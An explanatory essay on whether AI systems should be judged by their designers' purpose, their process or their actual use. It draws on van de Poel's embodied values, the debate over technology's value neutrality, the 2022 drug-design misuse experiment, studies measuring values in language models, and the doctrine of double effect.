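# How designers' purposes, the way a system works and its actual use bear on the ethics of AI systems

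## What it means to judge an AI system by its purpose, its process and its use

People can judge the ethics of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by what its designers meant it to do, how it works, and what happens when others use it. Philosophers of technology, engineers and legislators disagree about how much each should count. Their disagreement matters in practice because the three assessments often differ.

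Suppose a software firm builds a program that predicts which patients of a clinic will miss their appointments, so that the clinic can offer them a free lift. The program draws on records of unpaid phone bills, which the firm buys from a data broker without telling the patients. One clinic offers the lifts, and more of its patients get to see a doctor. Another books a second person into the same slots, so patients who do turn up wait for hours. Someone who judges the program by its purpose will think well of it, while someone who judges it by its process may object to the use of the phone records, even at the first clinic. Someone who judges it by its use will reach different conclusions about the two clinics.

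In the 1990s most writers on computer ethics focused on use. Brey (1998) observed that they tended to take certain hardware and software as given and ask how people ought to use it, or what rules should govern its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* holds that the field needs "responsible design" as well as "responsible use", because any technology makes some uses easier, and therefore more frequent, and hinders others. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for public bodies from the Alan Turing Institute, traces the harms that gave rise to AI ethics to misuse, abuse, poor design and unintended consequences, which involve the actions of both designers and users. The guide also divides the principle of fairness into data, design, outcome and implementation fairness.

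### Purpose, process, use and effects

Purpose, or designer intent, is both what designers mean a system to do and the good they mean it to serve. The appointment program's function is to predict absences, and the firm expects this to help people get access to a doctor. Designers usually also supply a use plan, which explains how to use the product to achieve its goal. The manual's pages about lifts are the program's use plan.

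Whether a harm counts as misuse can depend on how narrowly the system's purpose is described. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses a coding scheme that records the system's intended purpose and whether the harm arose within that purpose or through misuse. For misuse, it also records whether the deployer, the user or a third party misused the system. Suppose someone applied the scheme to the clinic that double-books. If the recorded purpose were "offering lifts to patients who might not come", the double-booking would count as misuse by the deployer. If it were "predicting missed appointments", the double-booking could just as well fall within the purpose, since the clinic used the system to predict missed appointments and acted on the predictions.

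Process is how a system reaches its goals, and it covers the target the system optimises, the data it learned from and the means it uses on people and other systems. It can depart from the designers' purpose before anyone uses the system. The firm cares about patients who have no way of getting to the clinic, but it has no measure of that, so it trains the program on past absences. As a result, the program picks out forgetful patients along with those who have no car. Past absences are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, calls it "goal misspecification" when a system's objective is an imperfect proxy for the developer's goal and causes unintended behaviour. The phone-bill records are also part of the process, and a patient could object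 to their use even if every prediction were correct.

Actual use is what users, organisations and societies do with a system, whether or not the designers planned it. Effects are what the system causes when it is used, for its users and for everyone else. If a clinic uses a system to double-book patients, the hours they spend in the waiting room are an effect of that use. The same use can have quite different effects from one week to the next, since double-booking hurts nobody when every patient on the list stays at home.

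Designers build a system, deployers put it to work in an organisation or a product, and users operate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, divides the roles similarly but separates developers of general-purpose models from developers of specialised systems. It also includes "affected stakeholders", whom an AI system's decisions or outputs reach only indirectly. In the invented case, the firm is the designer, the clinic is the deployer and the receptionist is the user. The patients hold none of these three roles, although they have the most to gain or lose. Roles can also overlap. A hospital that wrote such a program for its own wards would be both designer and deployer.

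### Intended, embodied and realised values

In 2020 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguished three kinds of values to describe the gap between what designers want and what happens. Intended values are those the designers aim at, such as safety, fairness or human autonomy. Embodied values are those a system serves by design when people use it properly. Realised values are those that result in practice.

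Three of his examples show how the terms differ. Engineers design a sea dike to protect people against flooding, and it does, so it embodies the value of safety. A bread knife can kill, but its makers designed it to cut bread, and killing is not part of its use plan. The knife therefore does not embody killing, even if someone commits murder with it. The makers of a badly designed pacemaker aim at the patient's well-being as sincerely as the makers of a good one, but the device does not embody that value because it fails to contribute to well-being.

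The pacemaker also shows that a system can fail to fulfil the values its designers intended, which is why van de Poel does not rely on intended values alone. If intention were enough, a company that sincerely wanted to comply with every published code of AI ethics would do so whatever its systems did.

He has two reasons for looking beyond realised values. First, people can observe them only once a system is in operation, but would like to know before then whether it respects moral values. Second, some of what happens in practice is weak evidence about the system. His example is a self-driving car that crashes and kills several people. One crash may not be enough to call the car unsafe, because exceptional circumstances or irregular use may have caused it. (A long run of similar crashes in ordinary driving would be evidence of how the car behaves under proper use.) Intended and realised values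 therefore share a weakness as grounds for judging a system, because one may really be judging the designers' intentions, a user's conduct or bad luck instead.

In these terms, the appointment program does well on all three counts at the clinic that offers lifts. The firm intended access to care, the program supports it when clinics follow the manual, and patients get it. At the clinic that double-books, the program still embodies that value because the clinic has departed from the use plan, but patients don't get the access the firm intended. The phone-bill records are harder to describe in this vocabulary. The firm never designed for respect for privacy, so the program merely fails to embody that value, and a patient may find this description too mild.

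The three-way distinction matters in practice because the remedy depends on where the gap lies. If a design embodies the value its makers intended but the results are still bad, changing how it is used may be enough. The firm could, for instance, forbid double-booking in its licence. The pacemaker needs a new design, because instructions to users cannot fix it. If nobody foresaw the harm, the designers may have to revise the values they started from. Van de Poel gives the example of a system that unexpectedly turns out to discriminate, whose designers may need to add fair treatment to their aims. He treats such redesign as ongoing work, especially for AI systems that adapt after release, since they may acquire properties their designers never intended.

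Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, applied the trio to 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences. Their reasons were similar, since intentions may never show up in a system and external factors may influence outcomes. They looked for gaps between the values that the papers stated as aims and the values realised. Such sorting takes judgement, and when three of the researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers, for values and other matters, they reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

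### Four things that "ethical" may describe

Someone who calls the appointment program unethical may be objecting to the people who built it, in which case their motives and the care they took matter. Or they may be objecting to the firm's decision to release it, which should be judged by what the firm knew, or could have found out, on the day of release. They may also be objecting to the program itself, as it behaves when clinics use it properly. Or they may be objecting to the result, a room full of patients who have waited since morning, however that came about.

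Verdicts on these four objects vary independently. Kind people can release a product carelessly, and a careless release can turn out well. If the firm had tested nothing and every clinic had happened to offer lifts, the outcome would have been good, but the release would still have been reckless.

Some disputes about whether an AI system is ethical disappear once the parties say what they are judging. Suppose a patient says a system is unethical because she lost a day's pay in the waiting room, and the director of the company that made it replies that decent people built it to help patients like her. Both may be right, since she is judging the outcome and he is judging the people who made the system.

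Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future) disagreed about what "accident" implies. One took the post to mean that a catastrophe caused by negligence is not an accident, and concluded that such events fall between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, wrote that when a company has deployed a product, "accident" sounds to him more like a way of assigning blame, since people describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and do blame Boeing for them. Most of this disagreement disappears if "accident" describes only the event. The crashes were accidents because nobody intended them, and whether Boeing was negligent is a separate question.

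*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the brittleness of such cars' vision systems, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had disabled that brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Asking only whether "the AI" was at fault obscures the separate judgments this case requires. The car detected the victim in time, but the decision to disable the brake is open to criticism, and part of that criticism belongs to the people who set the incentives.

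Other disputes remain even when people agree on what they are judging. Two people may both be judging the appointment program itself and still disagree about whether the double-booking counts against it. The director points to the manual. A critic answers that an overworked clinic given a daily list of likely absentees will be strongly tempted to fill their slots, and that the firm should have foreseen this.

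### Two related divisions

Two older three-way divisions partly overlap with the one between purpose, process and use. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined bias in computer systems as systematic and unfair discrimination, and sorted it by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes. Technical bias comes from technical constraints and decisions, and emergent bias arises only once people use the system in a real setting. Emergent bias clearly belongs with actual use, but the other two categories do not correspond to purpose and process. Pre-existing bias, for example, would include both a designer's own prejudice, which may shape what a system is for, and the prejudice of a whole society, which can enter through training data that nobody inspected.

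Zwetsloot and Dafoe sort AI risks by how the harm comes about. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they do so with malice, and accident means that a system behaves in unintended ways. They add a third category, structure, because a technology can also cause harm by changing the environment and incentives in which people act, without any accident or obvious misuse. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped to bring about the war, even though the trains ran as intended.

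The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks that result from widespread deployment. The clinic that double-books would not fit easily into any of these categories, because it does not intend to harm its patients, the program predicts what the firm built it to predict, and a single clinic is not widespread deployment.

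### Four positions

Philosophers and practitioners rank the judgements in four main ways. Some think only the user's choices matter morally, as Joseph Pitt does when he denies that artefacts have values of their own. They would hold the clinic alone responsible for the double-booking. Others give priority to the designers' purpose, and credit the program with the good the firm designed it to do, as long as it does that good when used properly. A third group thinks the way a system works matters in itself, so using patients' phone-bill records without their knowledge is wrong even if every patient gets a lift and sees a doctor. A fourth group treats the effects of actual use as decisive, so a well-meant manual does not excuse a program that leaves patients worse off.

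## The view that only the user's choices carry moral weight

The clinic that offers lifts and the clinic that double-books run the same program. Someone who holds that only the user's choices matter can argue that any moral difference between the two clinics must therefore come from the people who use the program. This argument relies on the value-neutrality thesis, the claim that artefacts have no moral value in themselves and that only people's uses of them do.

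Most philosophers of technology reject this view, but many engineers and members of the public take it for granted. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) collects examples. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a torture victim's skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote that engineers invented GPS to launch nuclear missiles and that it now helps to deliver pizzas.

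### The case for neutrality

Iba (2014), in *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, uses a simple model to show how one object can serve opposite ends. Each possible situation is a point, and a line connects two points if some action leads from one to the other. A new technology adds or removes lines. A tunnel, for instance, lets people go straight from A to B instead of going round by C. The tunnel may change a town a great deal, and Iba concedes in his title that the change may be for the worse. But he thinks the new line has no value of its own, and that values come in when people decide to travel along it.

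Neutrality also has a moral appeal, because it denies people the excuse of blaming their tools. Joseph Pitt, who published the fullest philosophical defence of the thesis in 2014, insists that machines don't make anyone do anything. Suppose the manager of the double-booking clinic tells a waiting patient that "the system" filled the slot twice. The system only predicted an absence, and the manager decided what to do about it. Iba thinks that attributing values to tools treats them like people, and that abdicating human responsibility is perhaps the most dangerous mistake a critic of technology can make.

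The philosopher Boaz Miller replies in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) that people also use the claim that technology is neutral as an excuse. Arms companies do this when they say they merely provide neutral tools. Albert Speer, Nazi Germany's armaments minister, later wrote that his technicians had no scruples because technology seemed neutral, and that he had exploited this.

The thesis doesn't justify the arms companies' excuse. If values belong only to people, they belong to makers as well as users, and Iba criticizes both. Anyone who infers "only the user is responsible" from "the tool is neutral" has left out the maker, and needs a separate argument for doing so.

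### Pitt's argument

Hammers and knives cannot show that every artefact is neutral, because a critic can always name another artefact, such as a gas chamber. Pitt therefore needs an argument that covers all of them. Miller and Heyndels reconstruct it in nearly the same way:

1. An artefact can carry moral values, in more than a trivial sense, only if people can identify those values empirically in the artefact.
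2. People cannot identify moral values empirically in artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts carry no moral values, or carry them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defends the second step by answering his opponents' best-known example. In 1980 Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses had deliberately built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses, so that Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches. Later writers have disputed the history. Pitt asks his opponents to find the racism on the drawings. They can point to the height of the overpass, but he sees no principled reason to call that number a value and not the depth of the roadbed. At the site he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

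He also doubts that anyone could say whose values an artefact contains. The football stadium at Virginia Tech may mean prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to the players. An artefact's effects can also defeat its supposed values. If the low bridges had led manufacturers to sell lower buses, people could have reached the beaches by bus.

Pitt concedes that objects can reflect values in a "trivial sense". Engineers who choose a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling may accept more risk, so the ceiling reflects how they weighed cost against safety. But he thinks this is true of human decisions in general and not special to technology. Miller answers that values built into objects can outlast the people who put them there. Attitudes to race in America changed after Moses, but the bridges remained. Software can be just as durable. In 2016, computers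 from the 1970s that ran on eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal.

Heyndels distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The strong version, which is Pitt's, holds that artefacts cannot embody moral values at all, so a single possible counterexample, such as a sea dike that embodies safety, would refute it. The weak version holds that artefacts can embody values, but that these values always conflict and cancel out. To defend it, someone would have to find a bad value in the dike that exactly offsets the protection it gives. Heyndels doubts that such sums make sense, or that they would always come to zero if they did.

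### Miller's attack and Heyndels's reply

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. He argues against the first that a value may be present even if people cannot detect it. He imagines a blind woman who admires great archers, and says an archer may embody the excellence she values even though she cannot recognise it. Miller also thinks values in artefacts are effective partly because people overlook them. An open political attempt to keep Black New Yorkers off the beaches would probably have met opposition, while low bridges go unnoticed.

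Heyndels thinks neither point refutes the premise. The blind woman might recognise a good archer by how the archer talks about the sport, or by feeling how steadily the archer draws the bow. A value also doesn't have to be identifiable by everyone. Programmers could tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts the owner's posts, even though people who cannot program could not. To refute the premise, Miller would need an example of a value that is present in an artefact but that nobody could identify by any empirical means, and he offers none. Heyndels does not endorse the premise either, because Pitt never explains who must be able to identify the value.

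Miller challenges the second premise by proposing a sufficient condition. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and has no other reasonable justification for those features. For example, some city benches have bars that divide them into separate seats. If the bars' only justification is to stop homeless people from lying down, the bench embodies hostility to them. Ruling out other justifications takes some investigation, since a council might reply that the bars help older people to stand up. Miller also points to artefacts that express values openly. A danger sign embodies safety partly through its shape and the way it reflects headlights, since drivers need to be able to read the sign for it to protect anyone.

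According to Heyndels, a defender of Pitt could accept everything Miller observes about the sign. The defender could agree that a warning needs a legible sign, but reply that the metal carries a message only because people read it. As long as both sides treat an artefact as merely a physical object, Pitt can answer each example.

Heyndels therefore denies that artefacts are merely physical objects. People make them intentionally, to do something, so describing them properly as artefacts requires mentioning function and intention. A car can malfunction, but nobody could tell a good car from a bad one using a purely physical description of its mass, shape and position. Pitt's questions about colour and weight have the same limitation. Someone who could describe a bridge only in those terms would miss any racism it might have, as well as the fact that it is a bridge.

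Heyndels also argues against the second premise that researchers can discover functions empirically and use them to identify values. Historians try to establish what Moses intended by checking sources and considering other explanations, and their disagreements are ordinary ones that evidence can settle. Sociologists also find functions that nobody intended, such as the way a totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity. Heyndels concludes that if an artefact's original purpose was morally good or bad, and most later uses have matched it, the artefact embodies the corresponding value. Dutch sea dikes and benches with spikes to deter homeless people meet both conditions.

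Heyndels counts users' purposes as well as the inventor's, so on his account an artefact's values can change over time. This answers an objection to accounts based only on designers' intentions, made by Michael Klenk, who explains embodied values through the actions an artefact makes possible. Heyndels also allows for harm without any bad intention. In 2009, users found that an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. On Heyndels's account, such a camera goes against fairness because it contributes to social inequality.

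The move from functions to values is the weakest part of the argument. Archival records can show that a council bought a bench to keep homeless people from sleeping on it, but not that this is wrong. Miller partly answers this by arguing that scientific observation also depends on theory and deliberation, and that here the theories happen to be normative. A defender of Pitt could reply that a finding that requires a moral theory is not empirical in Pitt's sense. Even so, Heyndels removes Pitt's support for his second premise, because values' lack of colour or weight cannot count against them if functions, which engineers identify every day, also lack both.

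The two sides disagree less about responsibility than they appear to. Heyndels agrees that blame belongs with people, and he thinks that calling an artefact value-laden should remind its makers of this. Miller thinks the dispute also matters in practice for what engineers may build. If death camps were neutral, engineers asked to build one would have to weigh its possible good uses against its bad ones. He thinks they should refuse without weighing them, just as people condemn slavery without weighing its economic benefits.

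### A drug-design model that proposed poisons

Heyndels's method works best for artefacts with one dominant use. Many AI systems have no such use, and in 2022 a drug company showed how easily an AI system could be used for the opposite of its purpose.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses generative AI models to search for medicines. Such models propose new molecules and score them, normally counting predicted toxicity against a candidate. Before a security conference convened by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the researchers tested what would happen if the score rewarded toxicity instead. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, reported the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). According to a later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in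 Oncology*, the system generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures predicted to be even more toxic. Nobody synthesised any of them, and the researchers withheld operational detail.

A King's College London press release, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), called the paper a "wake-up call" for drug discovery. The researchers also briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. But within weeks, von Csefalvay's *A different shade of grey* (2022) dismissed the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons as unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough of them.

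The experiment is more than four years old, and similar worries have arisen about AI for biology. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that can design antibodies against influenza but that someone could misuse to help viruses attach to host cells.

Defenders of neutrality can cite the drug-design case in support of their view. The same system can help design medicines or poisons, depending on what people ask of it, and in the experiment the researchers switched it from one to the other by changing their instruction. A model that can steer away from toxic molecules has to predict which molecules are toxic, and those predictions are equally useful to someone looking for toxic ones. The review similarly describes such methods as indifferent to the "sign" of their objective.

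Critics can answer that the ease of the change was a property of the system. The review notes that the experiment showed how easily people could redirect the search and how many candidates the search would produce, but not that any particular molecule was as toxic as predicted. Von Csefalvay's complaint that such weapons already exist concerns how much danger the system adds and does not answer the point about ease.

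Designers also have some control over that ease. *HybridMolGen*, a paper on a later molecule generator, acknowledges that the same method could produce toxic compounds. The designers built in mandatory toxicity filters and promised to release their models with safety constraints. Suppose two generators are equally good at finding medicines, but only one has effective filters. The same user with bad intentions will get further with the unfiltered one, so the difference must come from the tools.

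A neutralist can accept this and still deny that ease of misuse is a moral value. Iba's model already allows for it, since he says that a new way of reaching a goal brings its own drawbacks and side effects. On this view, ease of misuse is a fact about a generator, just as sharpness is a fact about a knife. That seems right, so the experiment does not refute the strong thesis. But it does count against the view that only the user's choices carry moral weight, because someone other than the user usually decides how easy a system will be to misuse.

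The case is a bigger problem for the weak thesis, which would require the system's medical value and its potential for harm to cancel exactly. But a good filter would reduce the potential for harm and might leave the medical value almost unchanged. If the two cancelled before the designers added the filter, they would no longer cancel afterwards.

### Values in what language models write

A drug-design model proposes molecules, and people judge which ones are worth having. A language model gives advice, criticises and sometimes refuses, so it gives researchers much more to examine when they look for values in it. They have tried to measure these values in real conversations and with surveys.

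In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. From a random sample of 700,000 conversations from 18 to 25 February 2025, they kept the 308,210 in which the answers required significant interpretation. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to influence a response. For example, if someone complained about a job that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, that could count as "personal agency".

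To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations and label the values. This produced 3,307 distinct values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, while three-quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

Many of the values Claude expressed depended on the subject. Some appeared in particular kinds of task more often than they would have if values and tasks were unrelated: "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice, "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. Claude's values also varied with those of its users. When it supported a user's stated values, it expressed at least one of the same values about a fifth of the time, but when it strongly resisted them, only 1.2% of the time.

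The method has limits that matter for Pitt's argument. Claude models identified the values in Claude's own conversations, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these models may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour. Human reviewers judged 98.8% of the extracted values they checked to be accurate, which supports the labels but doesn't settle what they describe. The labelling instructions also counted a value as Claude's when Claude endorsed a user's value and helped the user to achieve it, so some of the 3,307 values may really be the users'. The researchers say they are describing patterns in responses and make no claim about "intrinsic model properties".

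Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, do make such a claim. They put 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, to 106 language models. They asked every question in 625 contexts, which varied economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, each at five levels. That comes to about 150,000 queries per model. (The paper's overall figure of 31.8 million is roughly twice what this implies.) They then converted the answers into scores on ten basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, security and power:

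**v** = Σ_q **w**_q ⊙ Σ_a P(a | q) φ(a)

Here P(a | q) is the probability that a model gives answer a to question q, and φ(a) scores the answer on each of the ten values. For each value, the weight **w**_q is +1 if the question counts for that value, −1 if it counts against it and 0 if it does neither. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying separately for each value. Adding the results for all questions gives the model's value profile, **v**.

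The researchers compared these profiles with those of about 95,000 survey respondents. The models clustered in a narrow region at the edge of the human range or beyond it. Two people's profiles differed by 0.527 on average, while the twelve leading closed models in the paper's main comparison differed from the human mean by an average of 0.984. Nine of the twelve were closest to the rarest of five human types, which scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction and made up about 10.5% of respondents.

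Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models have values of their own, which they define as a latent and stable structure of preferences. Their evidence for stability is mixed. Prompts alone shifted most of the ten values in the two small models they tested in detail, although tradition was harder to shift. Some of the evidence that models' views resist change comes from a task in which models predicted the emoji in a tweet and often repeated the same wrong answer, which a model could do without valuing anything.

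Huang and colleagues doubt that a model's score for "valuing hedonism" on a survey scale designed for people reveals much about the model, and Zhang and colleagues admit that such scales may miss whatever is not human-like in a model's values.

Whether findings like these refute Pitt's second premise depends on what a value is. Pitt defines a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" that motivates people to act. On that definition, the studies don't refute the premise, because a model can write that honesty matters without endorsing anything. But Miller objects that the definition rules out values in objects from the start, and Heyndels agrees that this makes the second premise question-begging. Miller would call anything a value if it serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. If a model reliably recommends one course of action over another, something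 in it serves as such a basis, and researchers can investigate it by observation.

A defender of Pitt could reply that the values in a model's answers may come from the people who wrote its training text and those who trained it, just as the values in a printed sermon are the preacher's and not the paper's. This may well be true, and it explains how the values got there, but it doesn't show that researchers cannot identify them in the model. When different models receive the same questions in the same contexts and answer differently, the user's choices cannot explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues also found that additional training shifted models' value profiles, in directions that varied between model families.

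The studies therefore undermine the second premise as a general claim about what people can find in artefacts. They don't establish that a language model holds values as a person does, or that the values it expresses are good. Zhang and colleagues discuss values but still describe the models as "highly disciplined tools". Iba wrote that he might have to revise his defence of neutrality if advanced AI systems could one day make value judgements, and so hold values.

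The view that only the user's choices carry moral weight is hard to defend when designers also choose how a system responds to its users. Chomsky compares technology to a hammer, which works the same way whatever its owner uses it for. Claude, however, strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, often when people wanted harmful or unethical content, and someone at Anthropic had to decide that it should.

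## The view that the designers' purpose counts

When designers decide how a system will treat people, it is natural to judge the system by what they were trying to achieve. There are two arguments for doing so. The first is that nobody can say what an artefact is, or whether it works, without knowing what it is for. The second is that most people think it worse to harm someone on purpose than to cause the same harm as a side effect. If they are right, it matters whether a system's designers intended the harm it causes.

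### What a thing is for

Van de Poel and his fellow philosopher Peter Kroes think of an artefact as a physical object together with a use plan. Like Heyndels, they hold that a purely physical description of a thing leaves out what it is for. In 2014 van de Poel and Kroes used this idea to say when an artefact embodies a value. An artefact x embodies a value V if

1. its designers designed x for V;
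2. using x is conducive to V, which means that it helps to achieve V under appropriate circumstances; and
3. using x is conducive to V because they designed it for V.

The last condition rules out lucky accidents. Suppose a firm wants its delivery robots to be safe and fits them with a warning beep, which nobody can hear over the traffic. It also paints them orange to match its logo, and drivers notice the paint and steer clear. The firm designed the robots to be safe, and they are, but they don't embody safety, because nothing the firm did for safety's sake made them safer.

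Van de Poel includes the designers' intentions because he wants the value to belong to the artefact. If I promise to give you a vase, I have a reason to protect it from thieves, but that reason comes from my promise, not from the vase. The idea of a use plan answers the objection that intentions are just as external as promises, since an artefact that consists partly of a plan already includes something its designers intended.

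AI systems complicate the account because hardly anyone designs a whole one. Van de Poel counts five kinds of component: technical artefacts, people, the rules people follow, artificial agents, and the coded norms that govern those agents. On his extended account, a system embodies a value if components designed for that value make the system conducive to it when people and programs follow the relevant rules. The other components need not embody the value. The clinic that double-books could therefore build some respect for patients into its system without changing the program, for example by requiring the receptionist to ring a patient before giving the slot away.

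The same conditions apply to hostile purposes. If Winner is right that Robert Moses built his low parkway bridges to keep Black New Yorkers off the beaches, and the bridges had that effect, then they embody exclusion, even on days when nobody wants to swim. An equally low bridge that an engineer built to save concrete would not embody exclusion.

The history is disputed, and on this view the verdict on the bridges depends on it. If Moses only wanted to save concrete, the bridges would embody no exclusion, although they would be just as low and block the same buses. That seems right for a charge of racism, which ought to depend on whether somebody was racist. It is less satisfying as a complete account of what is wrong with the bridges, since a family that cannot reach the beach has the same complaint whatever Moses intended.

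### Filter bubbles that nobody intended

Van de Poel raises this difficulty himself with the example of a recommender system, a program that picks the next video or article for a user. Its designers want to serve their customers, but in use it systematically contributes to filter bubbles and echo chambers, where people mostly meet views they already hold. It thereby contributes to disrespect and untruth. Nobody designed it to promote either, so on his account it doesn't embody them. He admits this might seem mistaken.

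Van de Poel rejects the solution of dropping the designers' intentions from the account, because a bread knife would then embody killing. People can misuse almost anything, so artefacts would end up embodying far too many values.

Van de Poel's own solution is to treat design as continuing after release. Users may find a new way to use an artefact and teach it to others, and he counts this as redesign even if the object stays the same, because the use plan has changed. Designers may also notice a good effect they never planned and adopt it as an aim, and the artefact then begins to embody the corresponding value. If an unplanned effect is bad and keeps occurring, both designers and users eventually become obliged to redesign the artefact. The lack of intent to harm is then no longer a sufficient defence, and they have to design for the opposite value. Until they do, van de Poel would say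 that the recommender fails to embody certain positive values, not that it embodies negative ones.

The obligation is plausible, but it doesn't fix the account, because it concerns what the recommender's makers ought to do next and doesn't explain what is wrong with the recommender itself. The account also treats good and bad side effects unequally. A good side effect can become an embodied value if the designers welcome and adopt it, but a bad one that they knowingly leave in place for years does not become one unless they want it. Finally, the description "fails to embody truth" doesn't distinguish a recommender that spreads falsehoods from a pocket calculator, which also fails to embody truth but does nothing wrong.

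Van de Poel could account for the bread knife without taking this position. He could say that an artefact embodies whatever good or bad its *proper* use systematically brings about. The knife would still not embody killing, because killing is outside its use plan. The recommender would embody untruth, because it produces filter bubbles when people use it exactly as its designers hoped. City buses would also embody air pollution. Van de Poel might think this counts too much as an embodied value, though people do count pollution against buses. On this version, the designers' purpose would have a smaller role, since it would determine only which uses are proper.

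It also matters when the obligation to redesign begins. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) traces such consequences to three causes: lack of care, ignorance that reasonable care would not have removed, and indeterminacy, where the outcome still depends on events and choices beyond the designers' control. A team that never checked whether its recommender narrows what people see has been careless, and arguably had a duty to act before release. Indeterminacy is harder to deal with, and van de Poel thinks AI systems are especially prone to it because they adapt as they run. They may even "disembody" a value, changing so much that they no longer serve it. He therefore wants developers to monitor how their systems change and to be able to reverse the changes, for instance by restoring a stored version. As such a system changes, the purpose stated in its original design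 documents becomes a poorer guide to it.

### The doctrine of double effect

The argument from action would survive even if Pitt were right and artefacts had no values, because it concerns what designers do. It relies on the doctrine of double effect, the principle that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible where causing it as an end or a means is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person who kills an attacker in self-defence may intend only to save his own life. In 1949 Joseph Mangan gave a standard formulation, which permits an action with a good and a bad effect if

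1. the action itself is good or at least morally indifferent;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one; and
4. there is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Plausible versions also require people to minimise the harm and to consider less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer argued that they must accept some extra risk to themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to do so.

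Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with two pilots in a just war. In the version in McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), both pilots bomb a military facility and destroy the children's hospital beside it. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy into surrender, and he bombs the facility only because the explosion will also destroy the hospital. Both pilots make the same movements, cause the same deaths and have the same final aim, yet the doctrine permits only the tactical bomber's raid.

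Something similar can happen with software. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, sell programs that reject exactly the same job applicants, those who live more than ten kilometres from the workplace. In the town where employers use the programs, most members of one ethnic minority live further away than that. Alder's designers wanted to keep the minority out, and searched the data for an innocent-looking rule that would do it. Birch's designers wanted staff who would stay in the job, and found that people with short commutes stay longer. They foresaw, with regret, that the rule would also shut out most of the minority.

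Under the doctrine, Alder acted wrongly because it intended the exclusion. Birch did not intend it, even as a means, since its rule would keep staff just as well if the minority lived next door to the workplace. But Birch still has to show that lower staff turnover is a serious enough reason to shut out most of a minority, and that it looked for a gentler rule, such as asking applicants whether they minded the journey. Lack of intent is not enough to justify a harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor could not justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that she merely foresaw the death.

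A different firm might exclude the minority to please prejudiced clients. Its designers could say that they intended only to build a workforce the clients would like, and that harming the rejected applicants did not serve that aim. Few people would accept this defence, but philosophers do not agree on when a harm is so close to someone's means that the person must have intended it. Warren Quinn suggested asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose, and whether that involvement harms them. The firm does this, because its plan works by singling out the minority. Quinn thought such an action could be justified, but only by a larger benefit than would justify causing the same harm as a side effect.

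### Whether intention makes an act wrong

Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks the doctrine gives absurd advice. Suppose one of the pilots asks beforehand whether he may drop the bombs. She writes that it would be a "queer performance" to answer that this depends on what he would be intending, as if he should look inward for the answer. The reasons for and against the raid are facts about the war and the hospital. Likewise, if Alder or Birch consulted an ethics adviser before release, the adviser would presumably ask about turnover, commutes and the minority, not about the designers' feelings.

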